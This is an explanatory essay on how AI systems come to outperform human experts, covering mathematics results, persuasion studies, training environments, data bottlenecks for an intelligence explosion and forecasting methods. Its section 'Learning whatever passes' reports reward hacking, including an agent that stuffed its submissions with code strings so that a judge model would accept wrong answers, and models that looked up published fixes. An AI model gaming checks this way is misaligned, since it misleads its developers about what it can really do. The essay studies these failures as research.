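The experiment is good evidence that the models' programming skills transferred poorly, but weaker evidence that imitation prevents later learning. Like the other models, o1 first learned from human text, yet it did better, which suggests that reinforcement learning can at least partly correct this poor transfer.

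AlphaGo Zero's lead over a network of the same design trained on human games is a closer comparison. But that network didn't then train by playing against itself, so the result doesn't show that starting with human games would have limited how strong it could become.

Han and colleagues propose using rewards from the beginning of training, with simplified artificial tasks that teach general reasoning before a model acquires much knowledge. Easy tasks would make a first success more likely, but someone would still have to design a sequence of tasks that leads from these to general reasoning. In the arithmetic experiment, reinforcement learning failed to carry a skill into a new setting when only 0.1% of the earlier training data came from that setting. This suggests that each step in the sequence would have to be small.

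## Where have AI systems gone beyond human experts, and what were they trained on?

Outside board games, AI systems have most clearly gone beyond human experts in mathematics and persuasion. They have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and in written conversations they have persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. But the companies behind these systems have published very little about their training data, so we can't tell how much synthetic or adaptively chosen data contributed. AlphaProof, whose training is much better documented, learned mainly from such data, but it performed like a very good school-age competitor, not better than human experts.

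### Four possible causes

When an AI system outperforms experts, at least four things could explain it. Its training data may have taught it something the experts don't know. Reinforcement learning may have made it better at using what it knows. It may have used a lot of computation on the problem at answer time, for example to try many approaches. Or it may work faster than people and draw on more subjects than any one person has studied.

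The causes can also multiply each other's effects, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts before reinforcement learning and once in 100 attempts afterwards. The training alone raises its chance of success in a single attempt from 0.001% to 1%. Making 100 attempts without the training raises it to only 0.1%. With both, the chance is 63%, far more than the two separate gains added together.

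### AlphaProof

People had written little mathematics in Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses, so its developers were short of training problems. They trained a version of the Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems, about 80 for each original.

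A wrong translation could still be a useful exercise, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check the proof whether or not the statement matched the original problem.

The part of AlphaProof that searches for proofs began as a pretrained language model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, AlphaProof's developers trained the model further on mathematics, Lean and computer code, then began reinforcement learning, using Lean to verify proofs.

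When AlphaProof couldn't solve a competition problem, it generated variations of that problem and practised on them until it found a full solution. For example, if the task is to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n, an easier variation might cover only even numbers, or only numbers below 100. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave similar examples in an interview that Rute (2024) summarised on a discussion forum for Lean users. These variations are adaptively chosen data in a strong sense, because the system creates them for one problem it can't yet solve.

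AlphaProof and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This was a silver-medal result, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold.

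The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The DeepMind systems took up to three days on some problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand, so speed doesn't explain this result. Generated proofs and reinforcement learning probably explain much of their success, since there were so few human proofs in Lean to imitate. But AlphaProof also practised on variations of the problems while trying to solve them, which is both reinforcement learning and answer-time computation, so the score doesn't show what it could have done in nine hours.

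### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, relies more heavily on search. Language models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best earlier method of that kind needed 49.

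The language models' parameters stay fixed during the search. The models draw on their training to propose plausible ideas, but the improvement from one version to the next comes from computation at answer time and from a test that scores better programs higher, even those nobody has written before. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a system can go beyond published human work without new training data. It can do this only on problems where a program can score the answer.

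### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

In 2026, general-purpose language models began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had left open. Older tests had become less informative. OpenAI said its results on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had also funded the creation of Tiers 1–4 of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a well-known benchmark, so its models' scores there aren't ideal as independent evidence.

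Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test based on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, in one attempt, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

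OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

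Answer-time computation clearly mattered for the last three problems, because every success cost more than the original $300 limit. But Astra still failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems, and the whole exercise cost over $220,000.

Answer-time computation doesn't explain why Astra did better than the other models, since they all had the same tools and the same $300 budget, though $300 buys different amounts of computation from different models. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. That consistency makes the difference more meaningful than two solutions against none would normally be. Something about Astra itself must be better, which could be a larger network, better training text, synthetic exercises or more reinforcement learning, but the test doesn't show which.

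The models could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, far more than anyone could read, which may also have helped. But requiring proofs in Lean probably hid some successes. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

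### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI's experiments have produced far more results, though outsiders can check only some of what it says about them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the text its model generated to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. If that is right, the model didn't need a huge amount of computation at answer time.

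Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them. A proof can be new even if it combines existing ideas, but this reuse suggests that the model succeeded partly because of its wide knowledge of human work.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. This result relied much more on answer-time computation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that OpenAI used a large group of AI agents and that the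 effort reportedly cost millions of dollars. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That figure excludes failed attempts. If they took equally long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for each group of results, which is still modest for an open problem.

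The company hasn't published the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These would show which kinds of mathematics are difficult for the model, and might hint at what it was trained on.

### What mathematicians have checked

About 42% of the main results in the October release have Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean contain errors, possibly serious ones.

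Independent evidence supports at least part of OpenAI's claims. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's test, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of these solutions to the October release. Bloom had chosen the problems before the release, so OpenAI couldn't have picked easy ones.

A Lean check doesn't guarantee that a written proof is correct, because the Lean proof can differ from the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

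On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other researchers cannot yet check the claim.

### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI has published estimates of the computation used for the October results, the number of problems it tried and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But its announcement doesn't describe the model's training data or how much reinforcement learning it had. In September, OpenAI had said that a model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests that the training was effective,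 but it doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

The model may generate problems as well as solve them. Several mathematicians suggested that it had posed some of the questions in the October release itself, because they thought those questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't reply when a journalist asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model may have written questions only for this test, which would be quite different from training on its own questions, as Absolute Zero does.

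OpenAI said a little more about how it trained an earlier mathematics model. When Scientific American interviewed two of its researchers, one described reinforcement learning in general terms. The other said they had also increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprisingly large gains. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking time therefore both contributed to the model's performance, but the researchers gave no figures for how much.

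MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes how the Chinese company improved its M3 model's mathematical proofs. MiniMax strengthened the base model, trained a verifier to judge proofs, taught the model to revise its work, and added a search at answer time that develops many candidate proofs. The company says that M3 passed the gold-medal threshold on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a 2026 American competition. These are MiniMax's own results, and the scores reflect all four changes together.

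An advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each new result. This would help outsiders judge how much answer-time computation contributed, but it would not reveal the training data. To measure the effect of synthetic or adaptive data, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, and give both the same computation at answer time. No developer has published such a comparison for the systems behind the 2026 mathematical results. Synthetic exercises may well have been important, since Lean makes it easy to check them in large numbers, but there isn't enough public evidence to credit them with the results.

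### Persuasion

AI systems can also outperform experts at tasks where no program can check the answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The four experiments included 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

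This is strong evidence of an advantage in written conversation, because the samples were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. The evidence doesn't show that AI systems would have an advantage in person, where a canvasser can also use tone of voice and body language.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how quickly they could produce a lot of information on the topic. Coached experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. Because this comparison both coached the experts and limited the AI system, it doesn't show how much of the original gap came from speed alone.

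Imitation could explain this kind of advantage. A model that has read about almost every political issue can recall more relevant facts than a human debater, even if people have already written down every fact and argument it knows. Reinforcement learning may have made the models better at choosing what to say, but comparing them with people at human speed doesn't show whether it did. The models' persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence that systems need synthetic or adaptively chosen data to outperform experts.

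### Open-ended research

AI agents have done much worse when they had to work out for themselves how to answer a research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test based on two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Leading AI agents received each paper's central question, six days to work on it and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

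The agents had plenty of computation at answer time and could write code quickly, but these advantages weren't enough. The difference between their results in engineering and research may come from training. A developer can generate millions of programming exercises and check the answers by running the code, but no program can reliably judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question. This explanation fits the result, but we can't confirm it from the study without knowing how the developers trained the models.

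Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders understood the questions better than outside reviewers would, but they had already found their own answers and may have been too critical of a different approach. The study came before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so newer models might do better.

The results of the research test are compatible with OpenAI's mathematical results because the tasks differed. Most of the mathematical problems already had a precise statement, which a proof either settled or didn't. In the research test, the agents had to decide which experiments to run and what would count as a good answer.

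## What supplies the training signal once data must be better than people can produce?

Once data must be better than people can produce, the training signal comes mostly from checks, such as proof checkers, test suites and experiments. These can separate good work from bad even when nobody can demonstrate the good work. Leading models are already trained partly with such checks, but people still do much of the work of building the checks. They work best where checking is easy and exact. If a check is flawed, the model learns to produce whatever passes it, including bad work.

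### The people behind today's training

Models usually practise in a reinforcement-learning environment, which is software that responds to a set of actions the model can take. Each task has an instruction and a grader. For Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. In a copy of Airbnb's website, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and a program compares its answer with the right one. Other environments copy Excel or a Bloomberg terminal. People designed the original products, and in most cases people also write the tasks and decide what counts as success.

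| Item | Cost reported to or by Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computation used to train on one task | About $2,400, as estimated by the start-up Mechanize |

The last row shows why developers pay for good tasks, since a cheap, badly made task can waste more money on computation than it saves. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, which is still far less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

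Where no program can grade the answer, experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how the physician Alice Chiao grades medical answers for Mercor, a company that supplies tens of thousands of experts to AI developers. She uses cases from her own practice and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a vendor that copies PowerPoint and hires management consultants and designers to define a good slide deck. Vendors also buy companies' private code because its history contains real bugs and the engineers' fixes.

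Developers rarely publish the share of training computation that goes to reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, a large data supplier, who said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers only one vendor's projects, and the vendor has a stake in the trend.

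Firmer numbers are available for the open model Olmo 3 Think 32B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that its developers spent about five days on the final reinforcement-learning runs, then continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 chips. The continuation alone took about 113,000 chip-hours, compared with about 37,000 for the main round of training on example answers, including trials of four different settings. Neither figure includes the original training on text, so reinforcement learning's share of the total can't be calculated from them.

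### Do skills follow the data?

Leandro von Werra's essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that models do well on tasks for which developers have plenty of good data and tend to fail on new tasks. His main example is programming, where 28 million public repositories contain bug reports, discussions and more than a billion individual changes, as well as finished programs. Early language models were good at writing recipes and advertisements, which are common on the web, but poor at code and mathematics. They improved at code once developers used the repository data properly, and at mathematics once developers searched the web for university exercises and added synthetic problems. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math collected up to a trillion tokens this way.

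Training data for science is harder to supply. A published paper reports results but usually leaves out the failed experiments, adjustments and arguments that led to them. Von Werra thinks synthetic data can't easily fill this gap, because checking a scientific claim often means running an experiment.

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends this point to most work. He argues that the web is full of writing about tasks but has few step-by-step records of people doing them. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself. He compares training on writing about tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the board game Dominion, which has a lot of strategy advice online. A model can write more of this advice, but learning to give advice that sounds good is different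 from learning to win.

The pattern fits von Werra's argument, but programming and mathematics have both plentiful data and answers that are easy to check, so we can't tell from their progress which matters more. AlphaGo Zero started with no games and generated what it needed, because the rules supplied a perfect check. Von Werra also writes that there are no notable signs of generalisation, which is too strong, since Absolute Zero practised only on code and still improved by 15 points in mathematics. The Scale AI manager was more moderate, telling Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits.

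"If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now," von Werra writes. He suggests that reinforcement learning may be the most efficient way to first unlock an ability, which developers can then pass on through distillation. This doesn't explain where the first superhuman attempts come from.

### Extracting data and constructing it

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the senior research fellow Tom Davidson, asks whether a lack of data would stop a software intelligence explosion. He means a period in which AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next, while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant. He separates three kinds of shortage:

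- **Quantity:** developers need more of what they already have, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** the data teach the right skills but at too low a standard. Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help.
- **Coverage:** a skill is missing altogether. Finished spreadsheets, for instance, don't show the steps an analyst took to build them.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during the intelligence explosion. Forecasts of the explosion extrapolate software improvements, which by definition achieve the same ability with less computation and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

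Quality is a bigger problem. Davidson defines a "human-quality ceiling" as roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and what they have built. A good undergraduate's demonstration is below the ceiling. Filtering web pages, hiring specialists and copying professional software all bring data closer to it. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Davidson calls these methods extraction, because the skill already exists in somebody's head or in a product.

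No one can demonstrate better-than-human work, so developers have to construct the data. One method is to let a model think for a long time about a problem, then train the next model on the result. Suppose a model proves 30% of a set of theorems in a minute and 60% in a day. A new model trained on the day's proofs might prove 50% in a minute and more than 60% in a day. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way.

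Experts can also help construct data beyond their own ability. If they can recognise a good solution to a task they can't do themselves, they can pick out the model's successful attempts. Davidson takes this as a reason to think that data quality will keep rising past the level experts can produce. It should rise more slowly, however, because the model has to spend scarce computation on each example, whereas today an expert can often just write down what they know.

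Training data would be scarce for new techniques that AI systems invent. Today's models understand the transformer largely from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code that people wrote about it. A successor invented by an AI system would initially have only a handful of write-ups. These would probably not be enough, because language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A model that matched human researchers on old techniques might therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. Davidson calls the resources needed to fix this a "paradigm tax". Developers could address the problem by generating many varied examples of the new technique, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

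He concludes that these problems would slow the explosion but not stop it, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. This is his personal judgement about the period after AI systems match human researchers. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay their reaching that level, especially if skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly.

### Is the handicap the same at every step?

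Davidson illustrates his argument with a hypothetical intelligence explosion in which AI takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If missing data made each step take 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second one and a half months. Progress would still accelerate, because the second step would be much shorter than the first.

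This assumes that the handicap doesn't grow. Let t₁ and t₂ be the lengths of the two steps without it, and h₁ and h₂ the factors by which it stretches them. The second step is shorter than the first as long as

h₂/h₁ < t₁/t₂

In Davidson's example the right-hand side is 4, so the handicap could grow from 1.5 to almost 6 before progress stopped accelerating. But if the steps would have taken 4 months and 3.5 months without the handicap, an increase from 1.5 to only 1.8 would stretch them to 6 months and 6.3 months, and progress would slow down. How much the handicap can grow without overturning his conclusion therefore depends on how sharply progress would otherwise accelerate.

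There are reasons to expect some growth. Human experts can correct the model's demonstrations and tests during the first step, and Davidson expects them to keep contributing until fairly deep into the explosion, but later they can't. Harder skills may also involve longer tasks, which take longer to check. Human writing would probably lose its relevance gradually as new techniques built on earlier ones, so a model might get some help from it at first and less at each later step.

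The paradigm tax could also largely disappear if models learned to master a technique from a few examples, as people do. Davidson describes another possibility, in which data quality becomes steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. Past trends would then already include a slowdown that ends once data quality passes the ceiling, and progress would accelerate more than those trends suggest. He leans towards a single slowdown at the ceiling instead. He also points out that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, so if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is small.

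One reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned whether the explosion could begin at all. The reader argued that researchers need good judgement about a field that keeps changing, so progress might not accelerate until AI systems could learn from about as few examples as people do. On this view, the explosion can't be expected to produce efficient learning, because it needs efficient learning to begin.

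Reed objects that AI systems working alone in a data centre couldn't tell whether they were getting better at tasks they didn't yet understand. He adds that for some tasks, the information doesn't exist until customers or voters make their choices, so no simulation can supply it. Davidson replies that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm mastered both. Developers could therefore look for an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and need real-world data only at the end. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job.

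AlphaZero is a weak precedent for this because every game it learned had exact rules and a clear result. The recordings might also be less useful than their length suggests. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, warns in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods. His own work depends on a few top specialists in attacking AI systems, and he says anyone who tries to scale up too quickly will "just produce slop". Reed expects many such delays to add several years to the process.

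### Why checking can be easier than solving

Producing better data requires a way to recognise it, which is possible because checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Someone who cannot solve a difficult sudoku can still confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9.

Checking also has to be cheap, because failed attempts need checking too. If one attempt costs a, one check costs c, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a verified success is

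(a + c)/p

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 1 time in 100. If a program can check each attempt for one cent, a verified success costs $11. If each check requires a $1,000 laboratory test, a verified success costs about $100,000.

Formal proofs are the best case because Lean can check a finished proof even if finding it required an idea that nobody had had for decades, as long as the formal statement means what people intended. This helps explain why mathematics has produced some of the clearest superhuman results.

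Code is nearly as good, because a computer can run a program's tests in seconds. Von Werra notes that a model can often write the tests itself, which is usually easier than fixing the bug. But *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites failed on the correct fix. Tests also miss much of what programmers care about. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

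Research judgement is much harder to check. A well-chosen experiment can give a disappointing result through bad luck, and its value may become clear only after other scientists have built on it. Someone who could reliably pick the best of ten proposals would already have most of the skill the developer wants to teach.

Long projects provide little feedback for the work they involve. If a model runs a company for five years and the company fails, that one result is the feedback for thousands of decisions. Davidson suggests rewarding individual steps, which would give far more feedback per task, but somebody would then have to judge whether each step was good.

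When checking an answer requires a physical experiment, it can take longer than finding the answer. A model might propose an anti-ageing drug in an afternoon, but doctors could need decades to find out whether it works.

### Learning whatever passes

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a simple experiment in which a language model had to make a series of replacements, but the verifier checked only the last pair in the answer. An answer with only the last pair right earned the same reward as a fully correct one, so training can reinforce either the shortcut or the real skill.

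*Gaia2* (2026), an agent benchmark paper, reports a similar problem from training an agent on search tasks. The agent had to submit its findings in a single action, and a language model judged part of the content. The agent learned to fill its submissions with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. The exploit stopped after the developers added a general check on style.

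*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress was real. The researchers trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model, the verifier, to grade the answers against rubrics. They compared the verifier's grades with the majority vote of a panel of judges, which was more reliable. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time.

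Even with the better verifier, a good deal of the new credit was wrong. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly awarded points in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, whereas verifier and panel had disagreed on only 8% before training. A verifier that is usually right can therefore be wrong about a much larger share of the improvement, perhaps because the model had already earned the easy points and the new ones are more often borderline. But the share of wrong credit didn't rise during training, and the panel's scores closely followed the verifier's, so the model was mostly improving and wasn't getting steadily better at exploiting the verifier's mistakes. These percentages are estimates, because the panel can make mistakes too.

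Flawed checks also affect ordinary training examples. The audit of coding tasks re-examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, from a set that developers had used to train a programming model. In 19.4% of them, the attempted fix behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the bug report described.

Reinforcement learning probably makes reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero exploited flaws substantially more often on the same tasks. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

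Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to hacking as the mark of a good environment. Models had searched for published solutions and looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Developers remove such loopholes as they find them, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". *SimHack* (2026) warns that this work gets harder as models become more capable and environments more realistic. It introduces a method that uses a few trial runs to predict when hacking will rise sharply in a longer run. In coding experiments, half of the method's predictions were within about 11% of the actual time.

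Developers can also change the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) studied a small model that learned to write stories. When the model was trained directly on its own judgements, it inserted stray symbols and foreign words, and its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. A method that compares stories in pairs and changes the rubrics during training lowered the repetition score to 7.5. Less repetition is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the stories were better.

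### Mistakes that reviewers cannot see

All of these studies needed a better judge than the one used in training. Such a judge becomes harder to find as models pass the best experts. Chiao told Gold that models sometimes give answers she wouldn't have thought of. She can still recognise a dangerous one because she knows what usually happens to patients like those in her examples. A patient who read the same answer might notice only that it sounded confident. If a model's medical skill far exceeds hers, she will, like the patient, find it harder to recognise dangerous answers.

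Human approval can then make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right, 20 contain obvious mistakes and 5 contain subtle ones. A reviewer approves all the right answers and catches 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones. On average, 2 obvious and 4.5 subtle mistakes get through. The approved answers are more accurate than the original set, but subtle mistakes rise from 20% of the errors to 69%. A new model trained on these answers learns to avoid the mistakes the reviewer usually catches and gets little correction for the subtle ones.

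Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they all lack the same knowledge. Companies can also struggle to tell whether reviewers are using their own judgement. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company can know that its contractors aren't using language models. If they are, the supposedly human feedback would repeat the model's own blind spots.

Results can correct mistakes that reviewers miss, but some come slowly and are hard to interpret. A grandmaster may think a program's move is a blunder, but the game soon ends, and its result helps check that judgment. A doctor reading a treatment plan she doesn't fully understand may have to wait years for the outcome, and she couldn't judge the plan from one patient's recovery.

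## Do forecasts fitted to the imitation period still hold?

Forecasts based on how well models predict human text are now of little use for the leading models, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making it better at predicting what people write. Forecasts that extrapolate measured performance have held up better. On tasks that a program can score, models have improved at least as fast as the older trends implied. There is much less evidence that those trends apply to work a program can't score.

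### Turning loss into a date

Loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, but the curve doesn't show what a model with a loss of, say, 1.75 could do. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to interpret the curve that became known as the Direct Approach. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, however carefully she reads them, the model must be at least about as good at writing such papers as the scientists are. A forecaster can therefore ask how much computation it takes to make a model's text that hard to distinguish from human writing.

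Barnett and Besiroglu measure this by k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to tell the model's output from a human expert's. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program will nearly always finish a game undetected, since few games last that long.

For text, k depends on the reducible loss D. A judge who wants to be 90% sure needs about

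k = 1.76 × s/D

tokens on average. The slowdown factor s is how many times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal one. (Gundlach and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare two models, with an ideal observer and 95% confidence.)

Epoch AI built a forecast on this method, using 5,600 tokens for a typical scientific paper and a median guess of 53 for s. With these values, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.017, which takes about 10^31 FLOP on the rounded Chinchilla curve, a million times as much as the largest training run of 2023. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as it does for the leader in the convergence model, it grows a millionfold in a little over five years.

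Epoch AI's forecast, which draws each input from a wide range of values, gives a 57% chance that developers will have enough effective compute for transformative AI by 2030, with a median year of 2029. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI warned that these figures don't represent its researchers' overall views.

The dates depend heavily on guesses. Because loss falls so slowly, making a model's text ten times as hard to recognise takes about 2.8 million times as much computation. Epoch AI took its range for s from an internal poll. The middle 70% of that range runs from about 10 to 290, which changes the required computation by a factor of about three billion. Epoch AI then reduced most of the estimates, because the method gives only an upper bound. It reduced a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, for example, about 50-fold.

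### What the Direct Approach leaves out

The method gives an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. Barnett and Besiroglu note that a program can be very good at Go and still be easy to distinguish from a human player.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more competent while making its output less like human writing. In the AIME experiment described earlier, training nearly doubled the share of problems the model solved in one attempt, but it also made the model's answers begin in far fewer ways. A judge who knew those common openings could recognise the model sooner, so its k-performance would probably have fallen even as it got better at mathematics.

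The method is even less able to measure abilities above human level. When D reaches zero, the model's text matches human text exactly, so the method can't measure any further progress. If a model learned from a proof checker to write proofs that no mathematician would think of, its text would move away from the human distribution and its k-performance would get worse. A perfect predictor of human text might have abilities that no writer had, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

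Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, identified two key assumptions: that work indistinguishable from a human's is sufficient evidence of human-level skill, and that performance keeps improving as the scaling laws predict. Newer training methods don't refute either one. The loss law may still hold for text, although Barnett and Besiroglu caution that the Chinchilla version applies only to the model and data behind it. The upper bound can also still hold, since better methods would bring human-level AI sooner than imitation alone. But a bound based on imitation is of limited use to forecasters once developers are using faster methods.

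### Trends in measured ability

Many forecasters extrapolate test results instead of loss. Scores on a single benchmark are poorly suited to this because they can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines tests, so harder ones can measure progress after models master the easier ones. Fogelson and colleagues describe a similar index by Ho and colleagues, which estimates each model's hidden ability from its benchmark scores. That ability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation.

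Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later fit, using data up to September 2026, estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. By November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the trend as a doubling every four months.

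The forecast depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend. The last column below extends each trend for two years from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

| Basis of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
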